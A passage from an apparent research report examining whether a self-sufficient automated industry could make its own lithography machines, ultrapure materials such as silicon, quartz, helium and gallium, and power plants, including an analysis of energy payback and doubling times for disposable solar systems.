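| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature | Area for the same pattern (standard EUV = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | 0.4 |
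| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 1 |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 12 |
| Dry DUV (krypton fluoride laser) | 248 nm | 0.93 | 80 nm | 43 |
| Mercury lamp ("i-line") | 365 nm | 0.65 | 168 nm | 190 |

The i-line machine is the most attractive for closure. It uses a mercury lamp instead of tin droplets and a 20-ton laser, has glass lenses, and works in air. The lenses and stages still have to be very precise, but the tolerances are much looser than for EUV. However, the same circuit takes up roughly 190 times the area.

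Chipmakers can recover some of that density by exposing a layer several times with slightly different patterns, which is how DUV machines reach the 7-nanometre class. TrendForce notes that the extra exposures make production slower, more expensive and more prone to defects. If a layer takes four exposures, a fab needs four times as many lithography machines for that layer, and extra etching and deposition equipment.

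Electron-beam writing needs neither masks nor EUV optics. A narrow beam of electrons draws the pattern directly on the wafer and can produce features as fine as those of an EUV machine. The process is slow because the beam draws one spot at a time. Suppose the resist needs 30 microcoulombs of charge per square centimetre and the pattern covers half of a 300 mm wafer. A beam of 10 nanoamps would take 12 days to write one layer, compared with about 16 seconds for an EUV machine. At that rate, the 17 wafers in the earlier example would take nearly 17 years. Machines with many beams are faster but harder to build. Electron beams therefore make more sense for writing masks, which a fab can use thousands of times, and for making small numbers of special chips.

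Another possibility is to shrink the fab. Japan's Minimal Fab project uses wafers about 12.5 mm across and machines about 30 cm wide, and moves the wafers in sealed containers so the building does not have to be a clean room. This greatly reduces the amount of equipment a closed system would have to copy. But each wafer has less than a five-hundredth the area of a 300 mm wafer, enough for about one chip of 1 cm², and the features are far larger than those of advanced chips. Such a fab could suit an industry that needed thousands of simple controllers a year, but not millions of processors.

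The choice of chip generation depends on what will control the industry. Chips from the 1990s can run motors, valves and lithography machines, but they are poorly suited to running modern AI. Intel's Pentium Pro processor of 1995 had 5.5 million transistors, while Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion, about 14,500 times as many. If an automated industry needed modern AI to replace its engineers and operators, it could make the older chips its lithography machines need and still have to import the processors that run its AI.

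## Could it supply its own ultrapure chemicals and rare materials?

An industry with its own lithography machines would still need a steady supply of very pure silicon, gases and chemicals. On Earth, it could find the elements for these in rock, air and seawater. But purifying them would take a large chemical industry, and some are so dilute that extracting them would require a lot of digging.

### Why purity is different from scarcity

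In mid-2026 South Korean chipmakers began to run short of the highly purified carbon dioxide that advanced fabs use to clean wafers. Unpurified carbon dioxide, which is produced by burning fuel, was still plentiful. Fabs and their gas suppliers normally hold about a month's stock of the purified gas between them, but the total had fallen below that level, according to TechNews' *高純度 CO₂ 韓國庫存水位降至一個月以下，三星、SK 海力士承壓* (2026). Mujtaba (2026), in *CO2 Shortage Threatens Advanced Semiconductor Supply as South Korean Refineries Slash Output*, traced the shortage to oil refineries that had cut production.

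The extraction ratio measures whether a plant has enough of the atoms it needs, but does not account for contamination by other atoms. By this measure, a plant with a warehouse full of 99% pure silicon would have full closure for silicon, even though it could not make a working chip from it.

Chips need ultrapure materials because traces of other elements change how silicon conducts. A typical wafer is deliberately doped with about one boron atom for every 50 million silicon atoms to set its electrical resistance, so a similar amount of accidental boron would spoil the wafer. Metals such as iron and copper do damage at even lower concentrations.

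### From quartz to a wafer

Silicon is made from silica, usually in the form of quartz or quartzite, a rock that consists mostly of quartz. *Silicon* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, describes the world's resources as abundant.

An electric furnace heats the rock with coal or charcoal. The carbon removes the oxygen and leaves metallurgical silicon, which is pure enough for aluminium alloys:

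SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

A chemical plant then reacts this silicon with hydrogen chloride to make trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at about 32°C. Repeated distillation separates it from compounds of boron, phosphorus and metals. The plant passes the purified vapour and hydrogen over hot silicon rods, where the trichlorosilane breaks down and deposits polysilicon, a solid made of many small crystals. A crystal puller melts the polysilicon in a quartz crucible, dips in a small starter crystal and slowly draws out a single large crystal. Saws cut this crystal into wafers.

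| Stage | Typical purity | Foreign atoms per billion |
|---|---|---|
| Quartzite | 98–99.5% silica | Millions |
| Metallurgical silicon | 98–99% | 10–20 million |
| Polysilicon for chips | 99.9999999% or better | 1 or fewer |
| Wafer | Higher still for most metals | About 20 of boron, added on purpose, and 10,000–20,000 of oxygen |

Refining metallurgical silicon into polysilicon removes all but about one in ten million of the foreign atoms. Polysilicon purity grades usually don't count carbon and oxygen. The wafer contains more oxygen than the polysilicon did, because the melt slowly dissolves the crucible, but less metal, because the growing crystal leaves most metals behind in the melt.

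Experienced companies can still fail to supply ultrapure materials. Schnebele reports that in late 2024, the company running one of four US polysilicon plants announced that it would stop production there because it could not meet its customer's standards for quality and volume.

Having plenty of silicon does not solve the problem either. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that China made almost 80% of the world's silicon materials in 2025, but that Japan leads in ultrapure dichlorosilane, a gas fabs use to deposit thin films.

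### Pure materials need pure equipment

Anything that touches a pure material can contaminate it. Fabs clean wafers with hydrofluoric and sulfuric acid, and the best grades contain no more than a few parts per trillion of each metal. Steel pipes would add iron and ordinary glass would add sodium, so fabs use pipes made of fluoropolymers (plastics related to Teflon) and filters with pores only a few nanometres wide. They also rinse wafers with ultrapure water, which takes membranes, ultraviolet lamps and special resins to produce.

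Each of these items adds to the list of things a closed industry has to make. The pipes need a fluorine plant, which needs a fluorine mineral and more acid. The filters need a machine that makes finely porous film. Checking the result takes instruments that detect a few atoms in a trillion, and those use purified argon. Whether the list ends depends on r, the average number of new inputs each input requires, and nobody seems to have measured r for purification.

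The list probably ends, because a purifier can be dirtier than its product. A still leaves most impurities behind even if its walls are imperfect, and a second distillation removes more. The float-zone method purifies silicon without a container. A coil melts a narrow band of a silicon rod and moves slowly along it, sweeping impurities towards one end. An industry could start with crude equipment and use each purer batch of material to build better equipment, much as new lithography machines run on older chips.

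Recycling reduces the need for fresh chemicals, but it adds equipment. Polysilicon plants already collect the hydrogen and chlorine compounds that leave the hot silicon rods and turn them back into trichlorosilane. Used acid from a fab is harder to recycle. It may still be mostly acid, but purifying it until only a few parts per trillion of impurities remain is expensive, so fabs often pass it on to users who can accept lower purity. A closed industry could use it to leach ore.

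### Quartz for crucibles

High-purity quartz is scarce as well as hard to purify. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, another USGS summary, estimates that US producers sold or used about 100,000 tons of it in 2025 for crucibles, optical fibre, lamps and special glass. BloombergNEF estimates that two mines near Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply more than 80% of the commercial market (cited in Energy Connects' *China Announces Quartz Discovery Vital to Chips to Rival US Mine*).

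Spruce Pine's quartz is 99.999% silica because the rock there melted deep underground with almost no water and then cooled over 100 million years, according to the American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing*. Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, which both operate there, are the only companies able to make the premium grades economically at scale, according to the consultancy CRU's *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic*.

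Hurricane Helene interrupted work at both companies in Spruce Pine in September 2024. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China announced quartz deposits of more than 35 million tons. Goodin reports that early tests found purities of 99.995–99.998%, or 20–50 parts per million of impurities, compared with fewer than 10 at Spruce Pine.

An industry without access to either country's deposits could use cultured quartz, which factories grow from lower-grade natural quartz. Crucible makers rarely choose it because it costs about $200 per kilogram, while high-purity quartz costs between $0.50 and $12. But using it would raise the price of a wafer only modestly. If a crucible contains 60 kg of quartz and lasts for 1,500 wafers, the cultured quartz would cost $12,000, or $8 per wafer. A blank 300 mm wafer sells for around $100. Recycling would not help much, because a used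 crucible has usually cracked while cooling and is no longer pure enough to make another one.

### Photoresist

Most photoresists consist mainly of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, so a calculation by element would show almost nothing rare in them. They are difficult to make because the maker has to control the size and structure of the molecules, keep metals out, and repeat the result exactly in every batch.

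A fab spins a few millilitres of resist onto a wafer for each layer. *Photoresist vs Photomask* (Sean, 2026) explains that the fab strips it off afterwards. At 2 ml per layer and 30 layers, a fab that processed 1,000 wafers a month would use 60 litres monthly. A finished film 100 nanometres thick contains about 0.007 ml, so more than 99% of the liquid is solvent or excess. The industry could distil and reuse the solvent, but it would have to make new resist for every layer.

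Japan dominates the supply of photoresist. According to 愛傳媒's *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026), an opinion column from Taiwan, Japanese companies make nearly all EUV resist, and global photoresist sales are only a little over $2 billion a year, which discourages newcomers from paying for the research. China makes more than 60% of its own resist for the oldest optical machines but less than 5% of its resist for krypton fluoride machines.

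In June 2026 a rumour spread online that Japan's four main producers had stopped supplying China. The column found no confirmation, and China imported 21,100 tons from Japan in the first five months of the year, slightly more than a year earlier, according to customs data. However, the column argues that Japan has quietly stopped almost all new sales of the more advanced argon fluoride type by delaying licences. The claim is plausible, but it comes from a financial blog, and total imports cannot confirm it.

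Replacing an advanced resist is difficult partly because its developers need the lithography machine to test it. A closed industry would have to develop the resist and the machine together. Mercury-lamp machines make this easier because their resist is simpler.

Much of the supply of these hydrocarbons now starts with naphtha, an oil-refinery product. Chiang (2026), in *Naphtha supply risk adds pressure to semiconductor materials*, reports that war in the Middle East has raised costs but has not yet caused a chip shortage. An industry without oil could make hydrocarbons from carbon dioxide and hydrogen, but it would need more energy.

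### Helium and neon

Fabs use helium mainly to carry heat away from wafers. The world produced about 190 million cubic metres in 2025, including 81 million in the United States and 63 million in Qatar (Goodin 2026, *Helium and Rare Gases*). Almost all helium is a by-product of natural gas.

Much of the helium supply was disrupted in 2026. During its war with Israel and the United States, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and struck Qatari infrastructure, and Russia restricted its own helium exports in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). China imposed a temporary export ban on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). Taiwan was especially exposed because it had bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

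Chipmaking continued anyway. By July the United States had become the main helium supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). In November a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any companies shutting their plants (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). This is evidence that a varied set of suppliers, which a closed industry would not have, can cover a gap in supply.

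Neon is a poor replacement for helium because it conducts heat only about a third as well. It probably wouldn't cost 10,000 times as much, as a physicist told Marketplace it might. Helium sold for about $12 per cubic metre in 2025, so at 10,000 times that price the neon that the United States used that year would have cost $28 billion, which seems implausible when more than half of US neon goes into lamps. Volume is the bigger obstacle, because world neon production is less than a tenth of the helium that the United States alone uses for chips, optical fibre and controlled atmospheres.

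Recycling helium is more promising, though Goodin notes that large US users seldom do it. A hypothetical fab might use 100,000 cubic metres of helium a year. Air contains about 5 parts per million of helium, so even with perfect recovery the fab would have to process 20 billion cubic metres of air a year. If it recycled 95% of its helium, it would have to process only 1 billion cubic metres a year, or about 114,000 an hour, which a single large air-separation plant can handle.

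Neon already comes from air, which contains more than three times as much neon as helium. It makes up most of the gas in DUV lithography lasers. The war between Russia and Ukraine still limits supply from both countries, but any industry with an air-separation plant could collect its own.

### Gallium and rare earths

Gallium goes into fast radio chips, power electronics, lasers and LEDs. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) estimates that the world produced 900 tons of low-purity gallium in 2025, 99% of it in China. The United States used 19 tons and has produced none from ore since 1987.

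China began controlling gallium exports in August 2023 and banned those to the United States in December 2024. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a separate ban on exports to US military users remains in force.

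Manufacturers reprocess a substantial amount of gallium scrap, but Schnebele reports no US recovery from discarded products. Silicon can replace gallium compounds in solar cells and some radio amplifiers, but there is no effective substitute for them in many military electronics.

Rare earths are 17 metals, including the neodymium in the strongest permanent magnets. Despite the name, several are fairly common, and the crust contains about as much cerium as copper. The difficulty is again purity, because rare earths occur mixed together and are so chemically similar that refineries use hundreds of extraction stages to separate them.

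China mines most of the world's rare earths, around 270,000 of 390,000 tons in 2024, and refines an even larger share. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for seven of them, and some carmakers briefly stopped production because they lacked magnets. Buying from other countries does not always avoid dependence on China. According to USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026), some US imports from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia were made from material that came from China or Australia. Recycling recovers only a small share of rare earths. Motors can use iron-based magnets or electromagnets instead of rare-earth magnets, but this makes the motors heavier or less efficient.

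### Four reasons to import a material

| Reason | Example | What making it locally would take |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the local crust | Technetium, which has no stable form | A nuclear reactor, or imports |
| Present but dilute | Neon in air | More machinery and energy |
| Only a by-product of something else | Gallium from aluminium production | The main industry as well |
| Cheaper elsewhere | High-purity quartz | A higher price |

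An industry is physically unable to supply its own materials only if an element it needs is absent. Ordinary rock contains at least a trace of nearly every stable element, so absence rarely stops a whole industry on Earth, although a small site may have no usable source of a particular element. An element that is present can still be too dilute to be practical if extracting it takes more energy or time than the industry has.

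By-products cause a different problem, because their supply depends on demand for something else. Making a ton of aluminium takes about 4.5 tons of bauxite, which contains 50 parts per million of gallium. If the plant recovers half, each ton of aluminium yields about 110 grams of gallium. An industry that already makes aluminium can therefore add a gallium plant fairly cheaply, but one that makes steel instead has no bauxite processing to add it to.

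The price of a material is weak evidence of why a country imports it. In September 2026 China began to require deposits of up to 99.2% on Japanese dichlorosilane, on the grounds that dumping had harmed its own producers. Since China has its own producers, price explains at least some of its dichlorosilane imports.

### How much rock for a kilogram of gallium

If an industry had no bauxite, it could extract gallium from ordinary rock. Suppose a 100-ton factory contains 1 kg of gallium, or 0.001% of its mass. The continental crust contains roughly 17 parts per million, or 0.0017%. With 50% recovery, the extraction ratio is:

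R = 0.001% / (0.5 × 0.0017%) ≈ 1.2

The factory would have to process about 118 tons of rock to get its gallium, far less than the 4,500 tons of soil that the NASA team's lunar factory needed.

| Source | Gallium content | Rock per kg of gallium | Rock for US use in 2025 | Rock for world production in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauxite | 50 ppm | 40 tons | 0.8 million tons | 36 million tons |
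| Ordinary rock | 17 ppm | 118 tons | 2.2 million tons | 106 million tons |

Even the largest of these figures is comparable to the amount of ore that one of the biggest copper mines processes in a year. Using ordinary rock instead of bauxite requires only about three times as much digging.

Extracting the gallium chemically would be harder than digging up the rock. Gallium atoms are scattered among the aluminium atoms in common minerals, so the plant would have to dissolve most of the rock. At $10 a ton, mining and crushing would cost about $1,180 per kilogram of gallium, twice the average import price of $580 in 2025, before adding the cost of acid and energy. If recovery were only 10%, the plant would need 588 tons of rock per kilogram.

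Gallium is one of the easier trace metals to extract. Indium, which is used in the transparent conductive coating on display screens, makes up only about 0.05 parts per million of the crust. At 50% recovery, extracting a kilogram would take 40,000 tons of ordinary rock, so a 100-ton factory that contained a kilogram would need 400 times its own mass in rock. A closed industry could reasonably extract its own gallium, but it would do better to design its screens without indium.

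### Can common materials replace scarce ones?

In the 1970s, many people feared that industry would run out of minerals. *Age of substitutability* (Goeller and Weinberg, 1976) argued that industry could mostly switch to common ones. Its argument has three steps. First, society's largest needs are for materials with practically inexhaustible sources, such as iron, aluminium, magnesium, cement and glass. Second, engineers can find a common substitute for most uses of scarce materials. Goeller and Weinberg tested this by working through the uses of mercury. Third, with enough cheap energy, industry can extract the common materials even from poor ores.

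They concluded that people could live on such materials with little loss in their standard of living. The main exceptions were phosphorus, some trace elements for farming, and fossil fuels as a source of hydrocarbons. NASA's design for a lunar factory, which used 18 elements and aluminium wires, applied much the same idea to machines.

A later paper, *On the Material Basis of Modern Society* (2013), is less encouraging. It examined substitutes for 62 metals and metalloids in their main uses. For a dozen, the substitutes were inadequate or did not seem to exist, and none of the 62 had an excellent substitute for every main use. But Goeller and Weinberg did not claim that substitutes would work equally well. Heavier motors are worse, but they still let a closed industry run without neodymium.

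In *On the Practical Limits of Substitution*, Ayres criticizes economists for assuming, largely for convenience, that technology can overcome every barrier. He considers lighting the optimists' best example, since it progressed from animal-fat torches to candles, gaslight and electric lamps. But fluorescent tubes added a need for mercury and rare earths, and LEDs added a need for gallium. A closed industry could replace the mercury lamp in an older lithography machine with ultraviolet LEDs, but it would then need gallium.

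Small losses in performance can also multiply. The mirrors in EUV machines have alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light. After eleven reflections, 2% remains. If a substitute reflected 60%, only about 0.4% would remain, and the machine would need more than five times as much light to work at the same speed.

However, such a mirror needs only about 1.4 grams of molybdenum per square metre of coating. Molybdenum makes up about one part per million of the crust, so an industry could get that much from less than 3 tons of ordinary rock at 50% recovery. It could therefore use common materials for wires, motors and frames, as Goeller and Weinberg proposed, and extract scarce ones only for the few parts that cannot work well without them.

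## Could it build its own power plants?

Extracting and purifying materials takes a lot of energy, so a closed industry would need its own power plants. Each power source must deliver more energy than went into making it, and the industry must be able to make the equipment. Solar power easily meets the first condition, but not necessarily the second. Even if a panel generates the energy used to make it within a year, it may still need an inverter with imported chips.

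### How payback time limits growth

Energy payback time, T, is the time a power source needs to deliver as much energy as its makers spent on it. Suppose an industry's solar farms deliver 100 MW on average and have a payback time of two years. Adding 1 MW then costs 2 megawatt-years of energy. If the industry puts a full year's output, 100 megawatt-years, into new solar farms, it can add 50 MW, which is growth of 50% a year. In general, the growth rate g cannot exceed:

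g = 1 / T

New farms can help build the next ones as soon as they start up, so growth compounds and the shortest possible doubling time is about 0.69 × T, or 17 months in this example. If half the power goes to other uses, the maximum growth rate halves.

An industry can grow faster than this only by using energy from outside, as the solar industry did for decades. *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* (Louwen, van Sark and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 40 studies of silicon solar systems. Energy payback time was around five years in 1992, which would limit growth to 20% a year without outside energy, but installed capacity grew by an average of 45% a year between 1975 and 2015. Solar manufacturing therefore used more energy than the installed panels produced, and other power sources supplied the rest. By the mid-2010s, payback time had fallen to about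 one year. Louwen and colleagues estimate that by 2011, or by 2017 on pessimistic assumptions, solar panels had produced as much energy in total as the industry had used.

Published energy payback times can be too short for a closed industry. Analysts usually count each kilowatt-hour of solar electricity as the fuel a power station would have burned to generate it, about 3 kWh. Suppose making a panel takes 3,000 kWh of fuel and the panel generates 1,000 kWh of electricity a year. Its payback time by this convention is one year. But if factories burned all that fuel for heat, and electric furnaces needed 1 kWh of electricity to replace each kilowatt-hour of fuel, the payback time would be three years.

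### Why solar power would be the slowest sector

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, extends the idea of payback to every industry in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses US input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other. A steel mill's payback time, for example, is how long it must run to produce the steel needed to replace it, including the steel its suppliers use. Binder assumes that robots and computers do all the work and that factories run at emergency levels.

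| Sector | Payback with today's energy supply | Payback in an all-electric, solar-powered economy |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing equipment | 10 days | 10 days |

With current technology, the two energy sectors have the longest payback times, although electricity's is only a day longer than that of machine tools. The gap is far larger in the solar-powered economy. A gas-fired power station takes relatively little energy to build, because most of the energy it needs is supplied later as fuel. A solar farm needs no fuel, but its builders have to use nearly all the energy it requires before it produces any.

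A payback time of 572 days, or about 1.6 years, limits growth to a rate of 0.64 per year, or one doubling every 13 months. The economy as a whole would grow somewhat more slowly, because other industries also need time to reproduce their equipment.

### A solar system that lasts one year

Most of a modern solar panel's mass helps it survive outdoors for 25 years or more. An industry that doubles every few weeks would gain little from that durability. Binder discussed the case for cheap, disposable infrastructure in an interview with the research group Forethought, and he has designed a solar power system in which everything lasts only one year.

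The panel resembles the plastic sheeting that farmers spread over fields. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, compared with roughly 11 kg for an ordinary glass panel, and steel staples hold it to the ground. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. One absorbs visible light and the other infrared.

Making a square metre of this panel takes about 4.1 MJ. At a sunny site it delivers 40 watts on average, counting nights, so the panel alone repays its energy in 28 hours. Most of the remaining cost comes from moving and storing the power:

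| Distance to the user | Payback without storage | Payback with storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days |

At 1,000 km, the panels account for less than two days of the 10.4-day payback time and the electrical equipment for more than six. Storage shortens payback over long distances because a line without storage has to carry the midday peak, which takes about 2.5 times as much conductor as a steady flow.

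The batteries hold about 12 hours of average output, enough for a night but not for a week of cloud. Ten times as much storage would lengthen the energy payback time to about a month. However, the estimate is cautious in that it counts manufacturing energy as fuel but output as electricity.

### From ten days' payback to two weeks' doubling

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double in about a week if the factories that make it took no energy to build. Binder accounts for that energy by estimating how long each factory takes to make products that embody as much energy as went into building it. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 TJ to build and makes metal that embodies 62 TJ a year, so it takes about 16 days to match the energy used to build it.

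Over a working life of decades this cost would hardly matter. But in a fast-growing industry most factories are new, and have had little time to spread the cost of their construction over their products. The effective payback time therefore increases with the growth rate. For the 1,000 km system with storage, with g as growth per day:

effective payback = 10.4 + 154 × g

The fastest possible growth rate, g, is again 1 divided by this payback. This holds when g is about 5.4% a day and the effective payback is 18.7 days, so doubling takes 13 days.

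Delays add a little more. If an industry doubles every 16 days, a megajoule spent 16 days before a panel starts working counts as two spent on the day it starts, because the industry could have used the earlier megajoule to expand its power supply. With such delays included, Binder's doubling time is 16 days.

This estimate of the doubling time is a lower limit for the energy sector, not a forecast for an economy, and it depends on factories that nobody has built. Binder used the AI model Claude to size the lightest plant for each step and estimate how long it would take to build. Most of the estimates are two or three weeks, whereas a large factory now usually takes a year or more. By Binder's formula, if every plant took a year, doubling would take about seven weeks. He also assumes that the delivery vehicles break even in 38 days, whereas US trucking takes about two years. When he uses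 the equipment of today's industries, doubling takes 32 days before counting delays. The true doubling time could therefore be several times longer than the estimate, but energy would still grow far faster than it does now.

Some of the technology is also unproven. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency, but no factory makes panels from them on a large scale. The batteries store energy by turning iron oxide into iron and back. Their catalyst has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year.

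### Where the materials run short

The system uses mostly common materials, such as iron, aluminium and plastics, but the panels also need caesium, iodine and tin. The table shows how much of each material the system would need for 18 terawatts (TW), roughly the world's current rate of total energy use, and how large the system could grow before it used up known reserves.

| Element | Needed for 18 TW | World reserves | Reserves run out at about |
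|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 million tons | 0.19 million tons at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 million tons | 6.3 million tons | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 million tons | 6 million tons | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 million tons | 140 million tons | 540 TW |
| Copper | 15.9 million tons | 980 million tons | 1,100 TW |

Growing from 18 to 60 TW takes less than two doublings, so the industry could exhaust its caesium within a month. Binder expects that other perovskites could work without caesium.

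He suggests getting more iodine from seawater, at a higher cost. But seawater contains only about 0.06 parts per million of iodine, so each further 18 TW would require the iodine from at least 27,000 cubic kilometres of water, about two-thirds of what the world's rivers carry to the sea in a year. A different type of panel seems more realistic.

By Binder's figures, known copper resources, including deposits too poor to mine profitably today, would run out at about 1,700 TW of solar power. Covering all the world's land with panels would give about 6,000 TW, so copper would run out when panels covered less than a third of the land, not most of it as Binder writes. To build more, geologists would have to find much more copper, or designers would have to use more aluminium.

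The rate of mining would be a problem long before reserves ran out. The iodine for the first 18 TW equals more than 40 years of current world production. The equipment lasts only a year, so even an industry that stopped growing at 18 TW would need 16 million tons of copper a year for replacements, about two-thirds of what the world now mines, unless it recycled old cables and converters. Replacing the equipment would use only about 3% of the system's energy output.

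### Turbines, reactors and today's solar farms

Binder's panels exist only on paper. The power equipment that factories make today is difficult for different reasons:

| Equipment | Hardest parts to make | Main suppliers | Typical wait, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon solar farm | Pure silicon, cells, inverters | Mostly Chinese companies at every stage | Months for panels |
| Large gas turbine | Blades and vanes for the hottest section | Three leading turbine makers; four Western makers of blades and vanes | 3–6 years |
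| Large nuclear plant | Pressure vessel, enriched fuel | A handful of heavy forges; four main enrichment groups | About ten years to build |
| Large transformer | Core steel, windings | Many makers, but only one US producer of the core steel | 2–3 years |
| Grid battery | Electrode powders, separator film | Mostly Chinese companies | Months |

**Solar farms.** The world's factories can make more than 1,000 GW of panels a year, well above current sales. Because the Sun doesn't always shine, those panels would deliver about 150–200 GW on average. Solar cells need very pure silicon, though not as pure as chips do, and their features are thousands of times larger than those of an advanced processor. Of the power equipment in the table, panels are probably the closest to something a highly automated industry could make, apart from their electronics.

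**Gas turbines** are much harder to buy. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 110 GW of orders worldwide at the end of 2025, when manufacturers could make only 60–70 GW a year. It expects prices to reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2019 level.

By the summer of 2026, GE Vernova had a gas turbine backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW and quoted waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Mitsubishi had 35 GW of large turbines on order and planned to double its capacity (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). The three backlogs total about 221 GW, more than the entire industry produces in three years.

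Other estimates of the wait are longer. A Mitsubishi Power executive put it at five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), and Wood Mackenzie estimates six. Small turbines take only 18 to 36 months, according to Utility Dive. Buyers also have slightly more choice of supplier now that Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market, according to Patel's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026).

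These queues show that demand has outrun production, but not how hard a turbine is to make. The concentration of blade production among a few companies is better evidence of that difficulty. Business Report's *AI boom spins up demand for turbine makers*, citing The Wall Street Journal, lists four companies that dominate Western production of blades and vanes: Howmet Aerospace, Precision Castparts, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters.

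The gas that hits the first row of turbine blades can be hotter than the melting point of their metal. The blades survive because cooler air flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating shields the outside. To make one, a foundry pours a nickel alloy around a ceramic core and cools it so slowly that the whole blade forms a single crystal. Workers then dissolve the core to open the channels. Aircraft engines need similar parts, and Argus Media reports that alloy makers will have to divide their new capacity, due from late 2027 to 2030, among aviation, defence and power generation. Shortages of specialised workers are also slowing the turbine makers' expansion, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*.

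A closed industry could build steam turbines instead. These run at lower temperatures and can use ordinary alloy steels for most parts. They convert perhaps 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, compared with more than 60% for the best gas plants, which also use steam. Either kind of turbine would still need fuel.

The pressure vessel of a large nuclear reactor has steel walls about 20 cm thick. Its makers forge the largest sections from ingots that can weigh around 600 tons, and only a few companies have big enough presses. Most reactors also need enriched uranium. Construction is slow even with experienced suppliers. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about ten years each.

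**Transformers and batteries.** Large transformers use no advanced technology, and engineers have built them since the 1880s. But the core needs silicon steel whose crystals all point the same way, and skilled workers wind much of the copper by hand. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030. Grid batteries are easier to mass-produce than transformers, but most now use lithium, which makes up about 20 parts per million of the Earth's crust. Binder's iron batteries avoid lithium but return about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion.

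### Does fast payback mean closure?

Energy payback time compares the energy used to build a system with the energy it generates, so an imported part that takes little energy to make hardly affects it. A solar power system could generate the energy used to build it in ten days and still stop growing without deliveries of electronics.

Every solar farm that feeds a normal grid needs inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. Binder's system uses converters that raise the voltage for transmission. Both rely on silicon switches and control chips. The control chips can use decades-old designs, like those in older lithography machines, but the switches need a lot of silicon because they have to handle large currents.

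Binder allows 4 grams of switching devices per square metre of panel, which comes to 1.8 million tons for 18 TW. Most of a packaged device is usually copper, ceramic and plastic, but even if only 1% of the mass were silicon, the system would need 18,000 tons of it. The world's chipmakers use roughly 15,000 tons of wafers a year. Doubling the power supply every 16 days would therefore require a chip industry many times larger than today's.

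Power can be converted without chips. Sweden's first commercial high-voltage direct-current line, opened in 1954, used mercury-arc valves, large vacuum vessels in which current flows through mercury vapour. A closed industry could return to these valves, much as Ellery proposes to replace chips with vacuum tubes. It would then need mercury, and the heavier equipment would lengthen the payback time.

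The system also has to build itself without human workers, and Binder assumes robots are abundant. His installation times imply about 560,000 hours of work for each gigawatt at 1,000 km, mostly on transmission towers and batteries. Finishing that in 16 days would take about 1,500 robots working around the clock. Doubling an 18 TW system in the same time would take about 26 million robots, not counting those in mines and factories. The robots take little energy to make compared with the towers they put up, but the industry still has to make them.

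Lemoine (2025), in *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, reaches a related conclusion with an economic model. He calls solar panels a "manufactured resource" because machines and energy produce them, whereas coal and oil are extracted. In the model, abundant solar energy alone does not lead to lasting growth in output per person, because making panels also takes labour. Growth can continue if energy can replace the other inputs, or if robots make the panels and also use energy to make more robots. Even then, energy has to be productive enough at making more energy.

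That condition concerns the lifetime return, which is the energy a panel delivers over its life divided by the energy spent making it. A panel that recovers that energy in one year and lasts 25 years has a lifetime return of 25. Binder's system recovers it in 10.4 days and lasts one year, for a return of 35. If these estimates are right, disposable equipment need not waste energy.

### Why Ellery chooses nuclear power for the Moon

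Binder rejects nuclear power because large plants take so long to build, and NASA's 1980 team had rejected it too. Ellery, whose earlier designs ran on concentrated sunlight, now favours nuclear fission for the Moon because a reactor can run through the two-week lunar night.

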